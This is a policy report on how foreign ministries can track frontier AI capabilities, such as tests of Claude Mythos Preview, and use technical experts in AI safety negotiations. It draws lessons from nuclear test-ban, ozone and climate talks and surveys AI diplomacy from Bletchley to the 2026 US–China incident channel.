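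Membership doesn't guarantee access to models. Britain and the United States both belonged to the network when the White House asked companies to make AISI wait. Members also bring national interests to the technical work. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for sound measurement. Other governments presumably do the same, so a ministry should send someone who can recognise when a choice of method suits one country's companies.

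### Why the Netherlands is studying an institute

The Dutch government is examining whether setting up its own AI security institute would be desirable and feasible, and will take into account the institutes that already advise it on AI. Its strategy doesn't give the reasons, but it treats secure access to the most advanced models as part of protecting Dutch sovereignty. A company or an ally is more likely to share an unreleased model with a body that has secure computers and trained testers than with a foreign ministry. The EU already belongs to the network, so Dutch officials can learn something through Brussels, but an institute could let the Netherlands speak for itself on technical questions.

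Britain's experience is a reason to keep expectations modest, because AISI had tested frontier models for years and was still waiting in September. The Netherlands might do better to begin with a small team that tests open-weight models, checks published results and answers the AI envoy's questions. The team would be useful even if developers refused it access, and it could grow into an institute if they agreed.

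### The tracking lag for Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good case for measuring the tracking lag because several governments reacted in public. Four official steps have firm dates:

| Date in 2026 | Official step | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 0 |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its evaluation | 6 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on testing | 56 |
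| 3 July | Dutch ministers send their international AI strategy to parliament | 87 |

The British government moved fastest. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI had tested the model and already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder's report from the week of publication. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed a House committee's staff by 28 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director met with industry twice around the same time, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

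None of these people was a diplomat preparing for talks. The Dutch strategy is closer to diplomatic work, since the foreign minister co-wrote it and the AI envoy has to carry it out. It promises international work on advanced cyberattacks and on access to AI, but it does not name Mythos, and the work it cites on AI's risks, the International AI Safety Report, predates the model. On the public record, then, the tracking lag for the Netherlands was at least 87 days, counted from the announcement because the date of the first test is unknown.

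The real figure may be much lower. A strategy takes months to write and is meant to last for years, which is a reason not to name a model in it. Verweij could have read AISI's evaluation on the day it appeared, but his briefs are not public, so nobody outside the ministry can tell. The ministry itself may not know if it doesn't record when results arrive.

A lag of 87 days would have mattered, because an envoy who first heard of Mythos Preview from a July document would have learned of it after its successor was out. Anthropic released that successor, Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI described it as a modest improvement on hacking benchmarks.

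### Using AI models to follow AI models

A ministry can shorten the lag by having AI models do some of the reading. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an assistant that runs on a cheap computer with eight gigabytes of memory. It answers him on WhatsApp, searches a store of his speeches and other documents, and helps draft speeches and briefs. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (Balakrishnan, 2026), he said that after three months he did not dare switch it off. He feeds it only public material, so a thief would get little more than his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. He also insisted that a person in authority can delegate work but not understanding or accountability.

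fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* is more sceptical. This article from an American group that wants foreign policy to rest more on evidence warns that diplomats may not notice a model's mistakes unless they already know the subject. It cites a test in which popular AI tools failed to give accurate citations 60% of the time on average. Those tools are old by now and the figure is probably out of date, but the warning still applies. An official who can't tell a capped run from an uncapped one will not spot a summary that leaves out the cap.

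Bias is harder to notice than a false citation. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested several language models on 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some models favoured escalation in a crisis much more than others. All of them were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. The models also strongly preferred cooperation in international relations, particularly in American and British foreign policy. fp21 mentions only the escalation, which makes the models sound more uniformly hawkish than the study does.

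The tests seem to date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. Newer models may have different or weaker biases. A more recent paper, *The Foreign Policy AI Governance Gap*, does not rerun the tests. It argues that standard evaluations work poorly for foreign policy, where information is incomplete and experts disagree about what the right answer was. It recommends dividing the work into small, testable tasks and leaving people to combine the results.

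That division suits capability tracking. A model can search for new test reports every morning, translate the Chinese ones, and copy the version, budget and number of attempts into a table. An official can check each entry against the original in a few minutes. Whether a result should change the country's position is a much larger question, and the official should answer it without asking the model first.

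The ministry should test the tool before relying on it and again whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. It could use twenty old reports with known traps, such as the Cooling Tower result, and count how many summaries misreport the findings. To check for national bias, it could submit the same test result twice, attributed first to an American developer and then to a Chinese one, and compare the summaries. It should also use a second company's model to summarise reports about the first company's products. Confidential results should stay out of any system that the ministry's security staff have not approved.

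### A weekly routine

One named official in the AI unit should be responsible for the whole process, with a deputy to cover holidays and illness. The official doesn't have to be the ministry's best engineer, but does need permission to phone the government's testers and to send the negotiator a brief without waiting for several layers of approval. Superiors can correct the brief afterwards.

Every Friday the owner sends the negotiators one page. Each entry gives the model and version, who tested it and how, the date of the result and the date it reached the ministry, and the clause or position it affects. An entry for the week of 13 April might have read, "AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network with no active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts. Our draft treats this ability as hypothetical, so the wording needs to change." If nothing important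 happened, the note should be two lines long.

Some events can't wait until Friday. The owner should send a brief within one working day when:

- a model passes a test of a dangerous capability that no model had passed before
- a developer announces that it can't rule out a dangerous capability
- testers discover that a test the negotiators rely on no longer works
- a government gains or loses access to unreleased models
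- a model is involved in a serious incident
- a new result contradicts a figure in a text under negotiation

The first version of the brief can be short and rely on the developer's account, as long as it makes that clear. For Mythos, the negotiator would have had a half-page brief on 8 April and a correction on 14 April, the day after AISI reported.

Once a quarter, the owner should use the two dates in each entry to calculate the median delay. If results take two days to reach the AI unit but three weeks to reach the negotiator, the ministry has a problem with its approvals, and hiring another specialist won't solve it.

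## Putting experts in the delegation: evidence from nuclear, ozone and climate talks

A ministry that gets good briefs to its negotiators on time must still decide whether the experts behind those briefs should attend the talks, and if so, whether they should advise or negotiate. Governments have held summits on AI safety only since 2023, so most of the evidence comes from talks on older subjects. The most instructive case is a 1958 conference of scientists in Geneva, which reached agreement and then caused difficulties for years.

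### The Conference of Experts

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to settle how to detect cheating before any political deal, and the Soviets wanted the deal first. On 28 April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that technical experts study detection. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, explain that the State Department drafted the letter mainly to answer a Soviet propaganda success, without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, to the surprise of most American officials, who had no plan for what to do with the result.

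Two panels met from 1 July to 21 August, one from the United States, Britain, France and Canada and the other from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Americans tried to balance their members' opinions on a test ban. The chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was neutral, Robert Bacher was mildly in favour and Ernest Lawrence was against. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, who included a Nobel prize winner.

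The Soviet panel also had a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was crucial in deciding the Eastern position. The American panel had no diplomats. Its advisers included three fairly junior ones, and the State Department's officer in charge of disarmament was 33.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American scientists to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job" and did not expect them to need political guidance. This was a mistake, because no system could detect every explosion, and the president needed to decide how large a test the United States could risk missing. But when the National Security Council discussed a report on a test ban that April, it spent about 40 minutes on military strength and five on detection. The administration never chose a figure and left the matter to the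 delegation.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect. If no radioactive debris escapes, the only sign of such a test is its seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. The experts had data from only one deep underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). They considered three networks of monitoring stations, which they called control posts:

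| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, would identify 5% of one-kiloton explosions, 50% of five-kiloton ones and 90% of 20-kiloton ones |
| American | About 650 | Would identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions |
| British | About 170 on land, plus several ships | Would recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes the size of a five-kiloton explosion |

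Fisk suggested a report that described all three systems with their strengths and limits. Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. Fisk then asked Washington whether the British system would be an acceptable risk, and got no answer. The two sides agreed on a version of the British system with 170 to 180 posts. They expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from explosions of about five kilotons, and that inspectors could visit the sites.

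The scientists had in effect chosen the basis for a treaty, and negotiators worked from their figure of 170 to 180 posts for the next three years.

### New data, old agreement

The diplomatic talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The day before, the United States had fired the last shot in a new series of underground tests in Nevada. When American scientists compared the results with Rainier, they lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. The correction was well within the margin of error of ±0.4. But weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so if an explosion of a given size produces a weaker signal, many more earthquakes resemble it. The Americans now expected at least ten times as many unidentified earthquakes, or 200 to 1,000 a year. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the same change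 as a rise in the smallest explosion that the network could reliably identify, from five kilotons to about 20.

The Americans presented these findings in January 1959, and for months the Soviet diplomats refused to consider them. Meanwhile Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a test ban, had told the 1958 conference that this would not work. He accepted Latter's theory once he had seen it, and helped present it to the Soviet scientists. His willingness to change his mind against his own political hopes speaks well for him as an adviser. The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get round it.

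Experts from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to settle the seismic questions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that they split along national lines over the instruments, the theory and the choice of data. They even drew different lines through the same few explosions. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the two formulas were:

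American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas almost agree on the seismic magnitude of a 20-kiloton explosion, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. In 1958 the two sides had agreed on 10,000.

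Each side could get its result from real data. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, because seismic waves are often weak at that distance. The Americans thought that omitting them would distort the average. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. The meeting ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements.

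Pessimists about detection were wrong as well. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero. The 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 over the next three decades. The seismic dispute was only part of the reason underground tests were still allowed. The two sides also disagreed about inspections. In 1961, for example, the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three.

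Jacobson and Stein think that the American scientists' technical work in 1958 was probably as good as the knowledge of the time allowed. But the conference turned a provisional estimate into a fixed figure, and the governments had no agreed way to change it. An American who brought new data seemed to be going back on a promise, and a Soviet scientist had a reason to defend the old figure whatever the data showed. AI negotiators could easily end up in the same position. If a treaty had relied on the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of how fast models' hacking ability was growing, the other side might have mistaken the revision three months later for a bargaining move.

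A single numerical limit can also restrict two countries unequally. In early 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on conditions. American experts thought it corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales give later values of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet test site, so the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union. A threshold on training compute could be just as uneven if one country's developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

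### The ozone panels

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and use of these chemicals. Its parties must review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which now cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panels report their findings, and governments decide how to respond.

To change a limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the parties can use a quick procedure called an adjustment:

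1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms and a majority of the other parties.
3. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN has notified them.

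No parliament has to ratify an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments agreed at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, and its *Amendments* lists five amendments, the latest in 2016.

Five of the seven rounds came in the treaty's first twelve years. In 1987 the parties had agreed only to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. The adjustments of 1990 and 1992 required industrialised countries to stop using them by 1996, except for essential uses. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) records that the parties acted "on the basis of assessments" under the treaty. This does not prove that the panels caused the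 cuts, since companies were also developing substitutes that made the cuts cheaper. But unlike the test-ban negotiators, the parties had a common account of the evidence, which the panels provided, and an adjustment procedure that let them act on it without renegotiating the whole treaty.

The procedure would be too slow for AI. An adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to legal force. In the imaginary treaty on training compute, if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls by two-thirds every year, it drops below the threshold after about seven and a half months. A lower threshold proposed on the day of signature would still take effect more than four months too late. A new dangerous capability is also more like a new chemical than a new limit on an old one, so covering it under the Montreal rules would require an amendment.

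Climate diplomacy has a similar arrangement. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes the findings hard for a delegation to dismiss later, but a full assessment takes five years or more. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years, and the result informs their national targets without changing them. Governments that refuse to be outvoted on frontier AI might accept a review like this, but they could also ignore the result.

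### Does a bigger delegation get more?

Researchers can measure bargaining success by comparing what a country asked for at the start with what the final text contains, and then check whether countries with larger or more expert delegations did better. There are good reasons to expect that they would. For example, climate conferences hold many meetings at once, and a delegation of three, common among small states, cannot attend them all.

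But a country that can afford 50 delegates usually also has a large market, an aid budget and close allies, so it might have got the same result with 25. The measure of success has another weakness, which matters more when judging the value of experts. If a technical adviser persuades a minister to drop an unworkable demand, that sensible decision is recorded as a concession. It would be more convincing to follow the same country through several rounds of talks and see what happened when its delegation changed size for an unrelated reason, such as a budget cut at home.

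Research on national AI capacity has similar problems. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues start from the premise that direct evidence of AI's effects on international outcomes is limited. They compared an index of how ready 193 governments were to use AI in 2023 with four other sources, including measures of AI preparedness, online government and broadband access. The high-ranking countries were much the same in all five.

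Countries with high AI readiness also scored well on the study's main outcome, the UN's index of online government. This is weak evidence about diplomacy, because the two indices partly measure the same things, such as infrastructure and skills, and a country can run good online services without getting what it wants from a treaty. The researchers also followed countries from 2019 to 2023 to see what happened after a government adopted its first AI strategy. The main model used about 495 yearly observations from some 177 countries, and the effects were small and statistically uncertain. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues therefore treat readiness as a sign of potential and do not claim that it produces influence.

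The ranking is a poor guide to who matters in talks on frontier AI. Singapore scores 82.0, the Netherlands 74.5 and China about 70, partly because the index counts open government. Yet China's participation matters far more to an agreement on frontier models than that of the other two. A ministry should not offer its place in such an index as evidence that it can negotiate. For now the historical cases are more useful than the statistics, though they are few and each outcome had many causes.

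### Adviser, negotiator or separate track

A technical expert should normally join an AI delegation as an adviser rather than a negotiator. Jacobson and Stein regard scientists as obviously necessary as advisers but find their use as negotiators more controversial. An adviser can tell the head of delegation in private that a figure is doubtful, while an expert who has defended the figure for a week will find it much harder to admit this to the other side. The adviser still has to be in the room and should have the right to ask for a break before the delegation accepts a number or a definition. Scientists accompanied the diplomats who drafted the 1963 test ban treaty in Moscow.

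Jacobson and Stein recommend that leaders hear from several scientists and, if possible, watch those who disagree argue with each other. The scientists also need to have the relevant expertise. The American panel that studied how to detect nuclear tests in early 1958 had eleven members and no seismologist, although underground tests turned out to be the main problem. A delegation discussing biological risks from AI would make the same mistake if it brought only machine-learning researchers.

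Experts can reasonably negotiate the details of a test themselves, such as the number of attempts and how to record them. They need written instructions on what they may settle and what they must refer to their government.

A separate technical track is a good way to begin when political leaders are not ready to commit themselves. Frank Press, a seismologist in the 1959 American delegation, wrote in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test* that scientists had started the talks in order to lay a foundation on which diplomats could build. The experience of 1958 and 1959 suggests some rules for doing this with AI:

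- Ministers decide beforehand what risk they can accept. If they can't, the experts describe several options and recommend none.
- A senior diplomat attends throughout, as Tsarapkin did.
- The report gives ranges and names the findings that would change them.
- Both governments collect new data together where they can, since each will suspect results that only the other side has seen.

By 1962 the American government had come to doubt that scientists could stay out of politics in separate meetings of experts, and it declined to set up another working group. Instead, it sent scientists to Geneva to brief all the delegations informally. Over about six weeks, the scientists gradually won the confidence of the eight countries that belonged to neither bloc. AI security institutes could give similar briefings to governments that have no testers of their own. This would cost little, and more delegations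 would understand the clauses they were voting on.

### A clause for review

An agreement on frontier AI should say from the start how its technical parts will change. For the imaginary compute treaty, the clause might work like this:

- The threshold is in an annex and falls by about 40% every six months unless the parties decide otherwise.
- A standing panel reports twice a year, and within 30 days if two parties ask it to examine a new result.
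- The parties can change the threshold, or add a capability evaluation, by a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. The change takes effect after 30 days.
- A party that presents new data is not reopening the agreement, and the existing limits apply until the parties change them.

The automatic reduction roughly keeps pace with a compute requirement that falls to a third of its previous level each year. It also makes it harder for the United States or China to block updates until the threshold is useless. Neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets others outvote it, and a double majority would in practice give both a veto. If the threshold stayed the same by default, either could block every change. With an automatic reduction, a government that wants to keep the threshold unchanged has to persuade the others.

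As the threshold falls, however, it covers more and more harmless models. The panel therefore has to say when the reductions should stop, perhaps once a capability evaluation is reliable enough to replace the compute figure. Some governments will also find 30 days too short to consult their parliaments, and may prefer changes that apply provisionally and lapse after a year unless formally approved.

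### Where the comparison fails

In 1958 governments held most of the relevant knowledge. The British scientists worked with their country's atomic energy authority, and the American advisers included staff from the weapons laboratories and the government's detection network. Fisk worked for a company, but the test results belonged to the state. A diplomat who wanted the data needed a security clearance and a colleague willing to share it. Today companies, often foreign ones, hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI.

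Company experts also have a direct interest in the outcome, since almost any threshold will cost their employer or a competitor money. A delegation should question them, preferably from at least two rival developers and with government testers present, but they should not be in the room when the delegation decides its position. The ozone treaty offers a partial precedent, because its technology panel includes people from industry who know whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals work. But stricter ozone limits also created a market for substitutes that chemical companies could sell, whereas a developer that has to hold back its best model has no obvious replacement to sell.

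The pace of change also differs. Earthquakes were about as common in 1970 as in 1958, so each year of research brought seismologists closer to a stable answer. Frontier models change while people are studying them, so even an AI panel that did excellent work could be describing last year's models unless developers let it test new ones before release.

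## How foreign ministries have fared in AI safety talks since 2023

Governments have not agreed on any limit on frontier AI that an expert panel could review. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Three years of talks on the safety of frontier models have produced declarations, promises of further talks, and the founding agreement of an organisation in Shanghai. Science ministries and leaders' offices ran most of the early talks, and foreign ministries have led only occasionally.

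| Talks | Who led | Result on safety | What probably limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | British science ministry and prime minister | 28 countries and the EU recognised a risk of catastrophic harm | Knowledge |
| US–China, Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | No joint statement | Political will |
| Seoul, May 2024 | National leaders, then science and digital ministers | 27 countries and the EU promised to work on risk thresholds | Knowledge at first, then political will |
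| Paris, February 2025 | French president's office | About 60 countries signed a statement with little on safety; the US and Britain refused | Political will |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Indian electronics and IT ministry | A voluntary declaration with about 90 supporters | Political will |
| UN dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Two ambassadors to the UN | A summary by the co-chairs | Political will and the format |
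| Shanghai organisation, July 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry | A founding agreement with general aims | Unclear |
| US–China, May to November 2026 | US Treasury; Chinese economic officials; both presidents | A dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding on military AI | Political will on limits, drafting on the channel |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit, and his science ministry organised it. The United States sent its vice-president and commerce secretary, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Getting American and Chinese officials to sign the same declaration was a diplomatic success. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

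The governments at Bletchley had plenty of political will, but no one knew much about what to test or how. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute only that week. To help fill that gap in knowledge, the governments sensibly commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

The Seoul summit went further. Ministers promised to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a more definite promise. Each would publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy any model it could not keep below them. The governments left the companies to set the thresholds, which was defensible in May 2024 because hardly anyone could have justified a common one.

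At the Paris summit, nine months after Seoul, governments presented no common thresholds for AI risk. President Emmanuel Macron's office had widened the agenda to investment, jobs and the environment. The final statement, which China and India signed, praised the two earlier summits and noted AI companies' voluntary commitments.

Heijmans and colleagues attribute the British refusal to sign to a fear that overregulation would stifle innovation, but that was closer to the argument of the American vice-president, JD Vance. The British government said at the time that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Whichever explanation is right, neither Britain nor the United States lacked expertise. Their testing institutes were two of the most capable in the world and had already tested models together. If Britain meant what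 it said, its officials' expertise may even have made it less willing to sign, because they found so little in the statement about the risks they were studying.

In New Delhi, the United States and Britain rejoined the supporters of the summit declaration, which China also backed. India's electronics and IT ministry had built the summit around using AI for development. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation and rejected global governance of AI at the summit. His government could still support the declaration because it was voluntary.

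Over these four summits, the number of supporters roughly tripled while the commitments on safety became weaker. A text for 90 governments is bound to be vaguer than one for ten, but the hosts had also moved the agenda away from safety. India wanted to talk about access and adoption, as do most countries that have no frontier developer.

### Washington and Beijing

Diplomats had their best chance to lead on 14 May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from technical ministries. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about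 American restrictions on their technology industry. Both delegations had access to expertise, but the two governments wanted to discuss different things, and they did not hold a second round.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It was easy to write because it concerned one clearly identifiable decision and didn't require defining an AI model.

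The next official talks grew out of President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But the foreign ministries did not take charge. Before the visit, Fudan University had noted a Wall Street Journal report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States. In September, Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese economic officials. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that the meetings also covered trade.

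The clear advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent could speak for the president and already had a working relationship with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks. However, the Treasury has no team that tests frontier models, and officials who are also bargaining over tariffs may treat an AI clause as something to trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

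In November Bessent raised expectations a little. He told a New York audience that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list this subject.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent called their understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip, but he described it in three ways in a single television interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

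- Humans should always be involved in "any" military decisions that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous for "major" military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The broadest version of human control would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrowest would let a general approve an operation and leave everything after that to machines. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's wish to keep AI under human control, but its account contains no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Lima sentence covered much less, but its wording was the same in both capitals. In Shenzhen, a lawyer and a military AI specialist could have offered the presidents three or four words to fix the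 scope, though the presidents might not have accepted them.

### The UN dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Career diplomats lead the Dialogue, and its first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia. López had long experience of General Assembly committees, and Tammsaar had been Estonia's under-secretary for political affairs, according to SDG News' *H.E. Egriselda López and H.E. Rein Tammsaar* (2026). Both were very well qualified to keep 193 governments in one process, but neither had a technical career.

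The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, puts the number of countries at more than 170. Neither figure supports the description in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* of the dialogue as the first AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state, according to the Global Network Initiative.

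The four themes of the UN's AI governance dialogue included safe AI, AI's social and economic effects, and help for countries that lack access to AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. IISD reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first and red lines second among his four priorities. But the themes that came up most often in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access, infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation.

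The summary commits nobody, because the co-chairs wrote it after the session and no delegation had to accept its wording. Better experts could not have turned it into an agreement on testing. Tammsaar considered the platform the main achievement and hoped that coalitions would continue the work. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, likewise see the dialogue as a rare opportunity when other routes to cooperation are narrowing (2026, in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

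The second session is due to be held over two days in New York in May 2027, with South Korea's UN ambassador as one of the co-chairs. New York suits foreign ministries, because almost every country has a mission there, but digital ministries and AI testers would have to fly in. Two days will not be enough to draft an agreement from scratch, so a government that wants the session to produce something on safety should draft a short text with a few others beforehand, perhaps on incident reporting, and invite more countries to join in New York.

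### China's foreign ministry and the Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

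Twenty-nine countries signed that day. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos also signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica followed on 30 and 31 July, most of them signing in front of Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). This brought the total to 37 in just over two weeks.

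The signatories' representatives were a more mixed group than China's. The foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan signed for their countries, but Kazakhstan sent its AI minister, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs and Russia a presidential deputy chief of staff. Brunei's signatory was responsible for transport, and several others were ambassadors in Beijing. Many of them are unlikely to have followed the drafting themselves, so their advisers at home mattered more than their titles.

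The agreement was an ordinary diplomatic success for China's foreign ministry. The ministry found a legal form that suited dozens of governments, persuaded them to send someone with authority to sign, and had the UN secretary-general at the ceremony. It has also become more prominent on AI within China's government, at least in public. China sent a science official to Bletchley in 2023, but its foreign minister signed an AI treaty in 2026. A vice-mayor quoted in the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) called the accompanying conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI.

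Setting up a separate body in Shanghai is in some tension with China's support for the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu stressed that support to a UN envoy in 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025). China can answer that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that many separate organisations exist around the UN. But the Shanghai body also gives China influence over staff and agenda that it does not have in New York.

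The aims in the foreign ministry's account are too general to show whether WAICO will do anything about frontier safety. China is the only signatory named so far with frontier developers of its own. If those developers gave WAICO's staff early access to their models, the organisation could become the first international body to test them. Without such access, it will probably concentrate on training, infrastructure and help with using Chinese AI, which many members want more than testing. Before a government ratifies the agreement, its diplomats should ask three questions that require no engineering expertise: who will pay the staff, how members vote, and whether the organisation may publish a test result that embarrasses a Chinese company.

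### What counts as an "incident"

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the most concrete result of these talks on frontier AI. It also shows how a term can lose its meaning as negotiators agree on a text.

Before the summit, US officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House fact sheet then announced a channel for "SI incidents" (SI is short for super intelligence), but it did not include the national security condition or define the term. In November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving either side's SI models. These three versions cover different sets of events.

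The term "AI" in "AI incidents" is another complication. The White House announced that both presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's foreign ministry calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms humans in almost every field. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so it probably did not intend to narrow the channel's scope. Still, a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent and so fell outside that scope.

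On the published evidence, the United States and China have committed only to having a channel. Neither has publicly promised to send alerts, to send them by a deadline or to answer them, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what notice each side would give. The two governments may have settled some of this in private.

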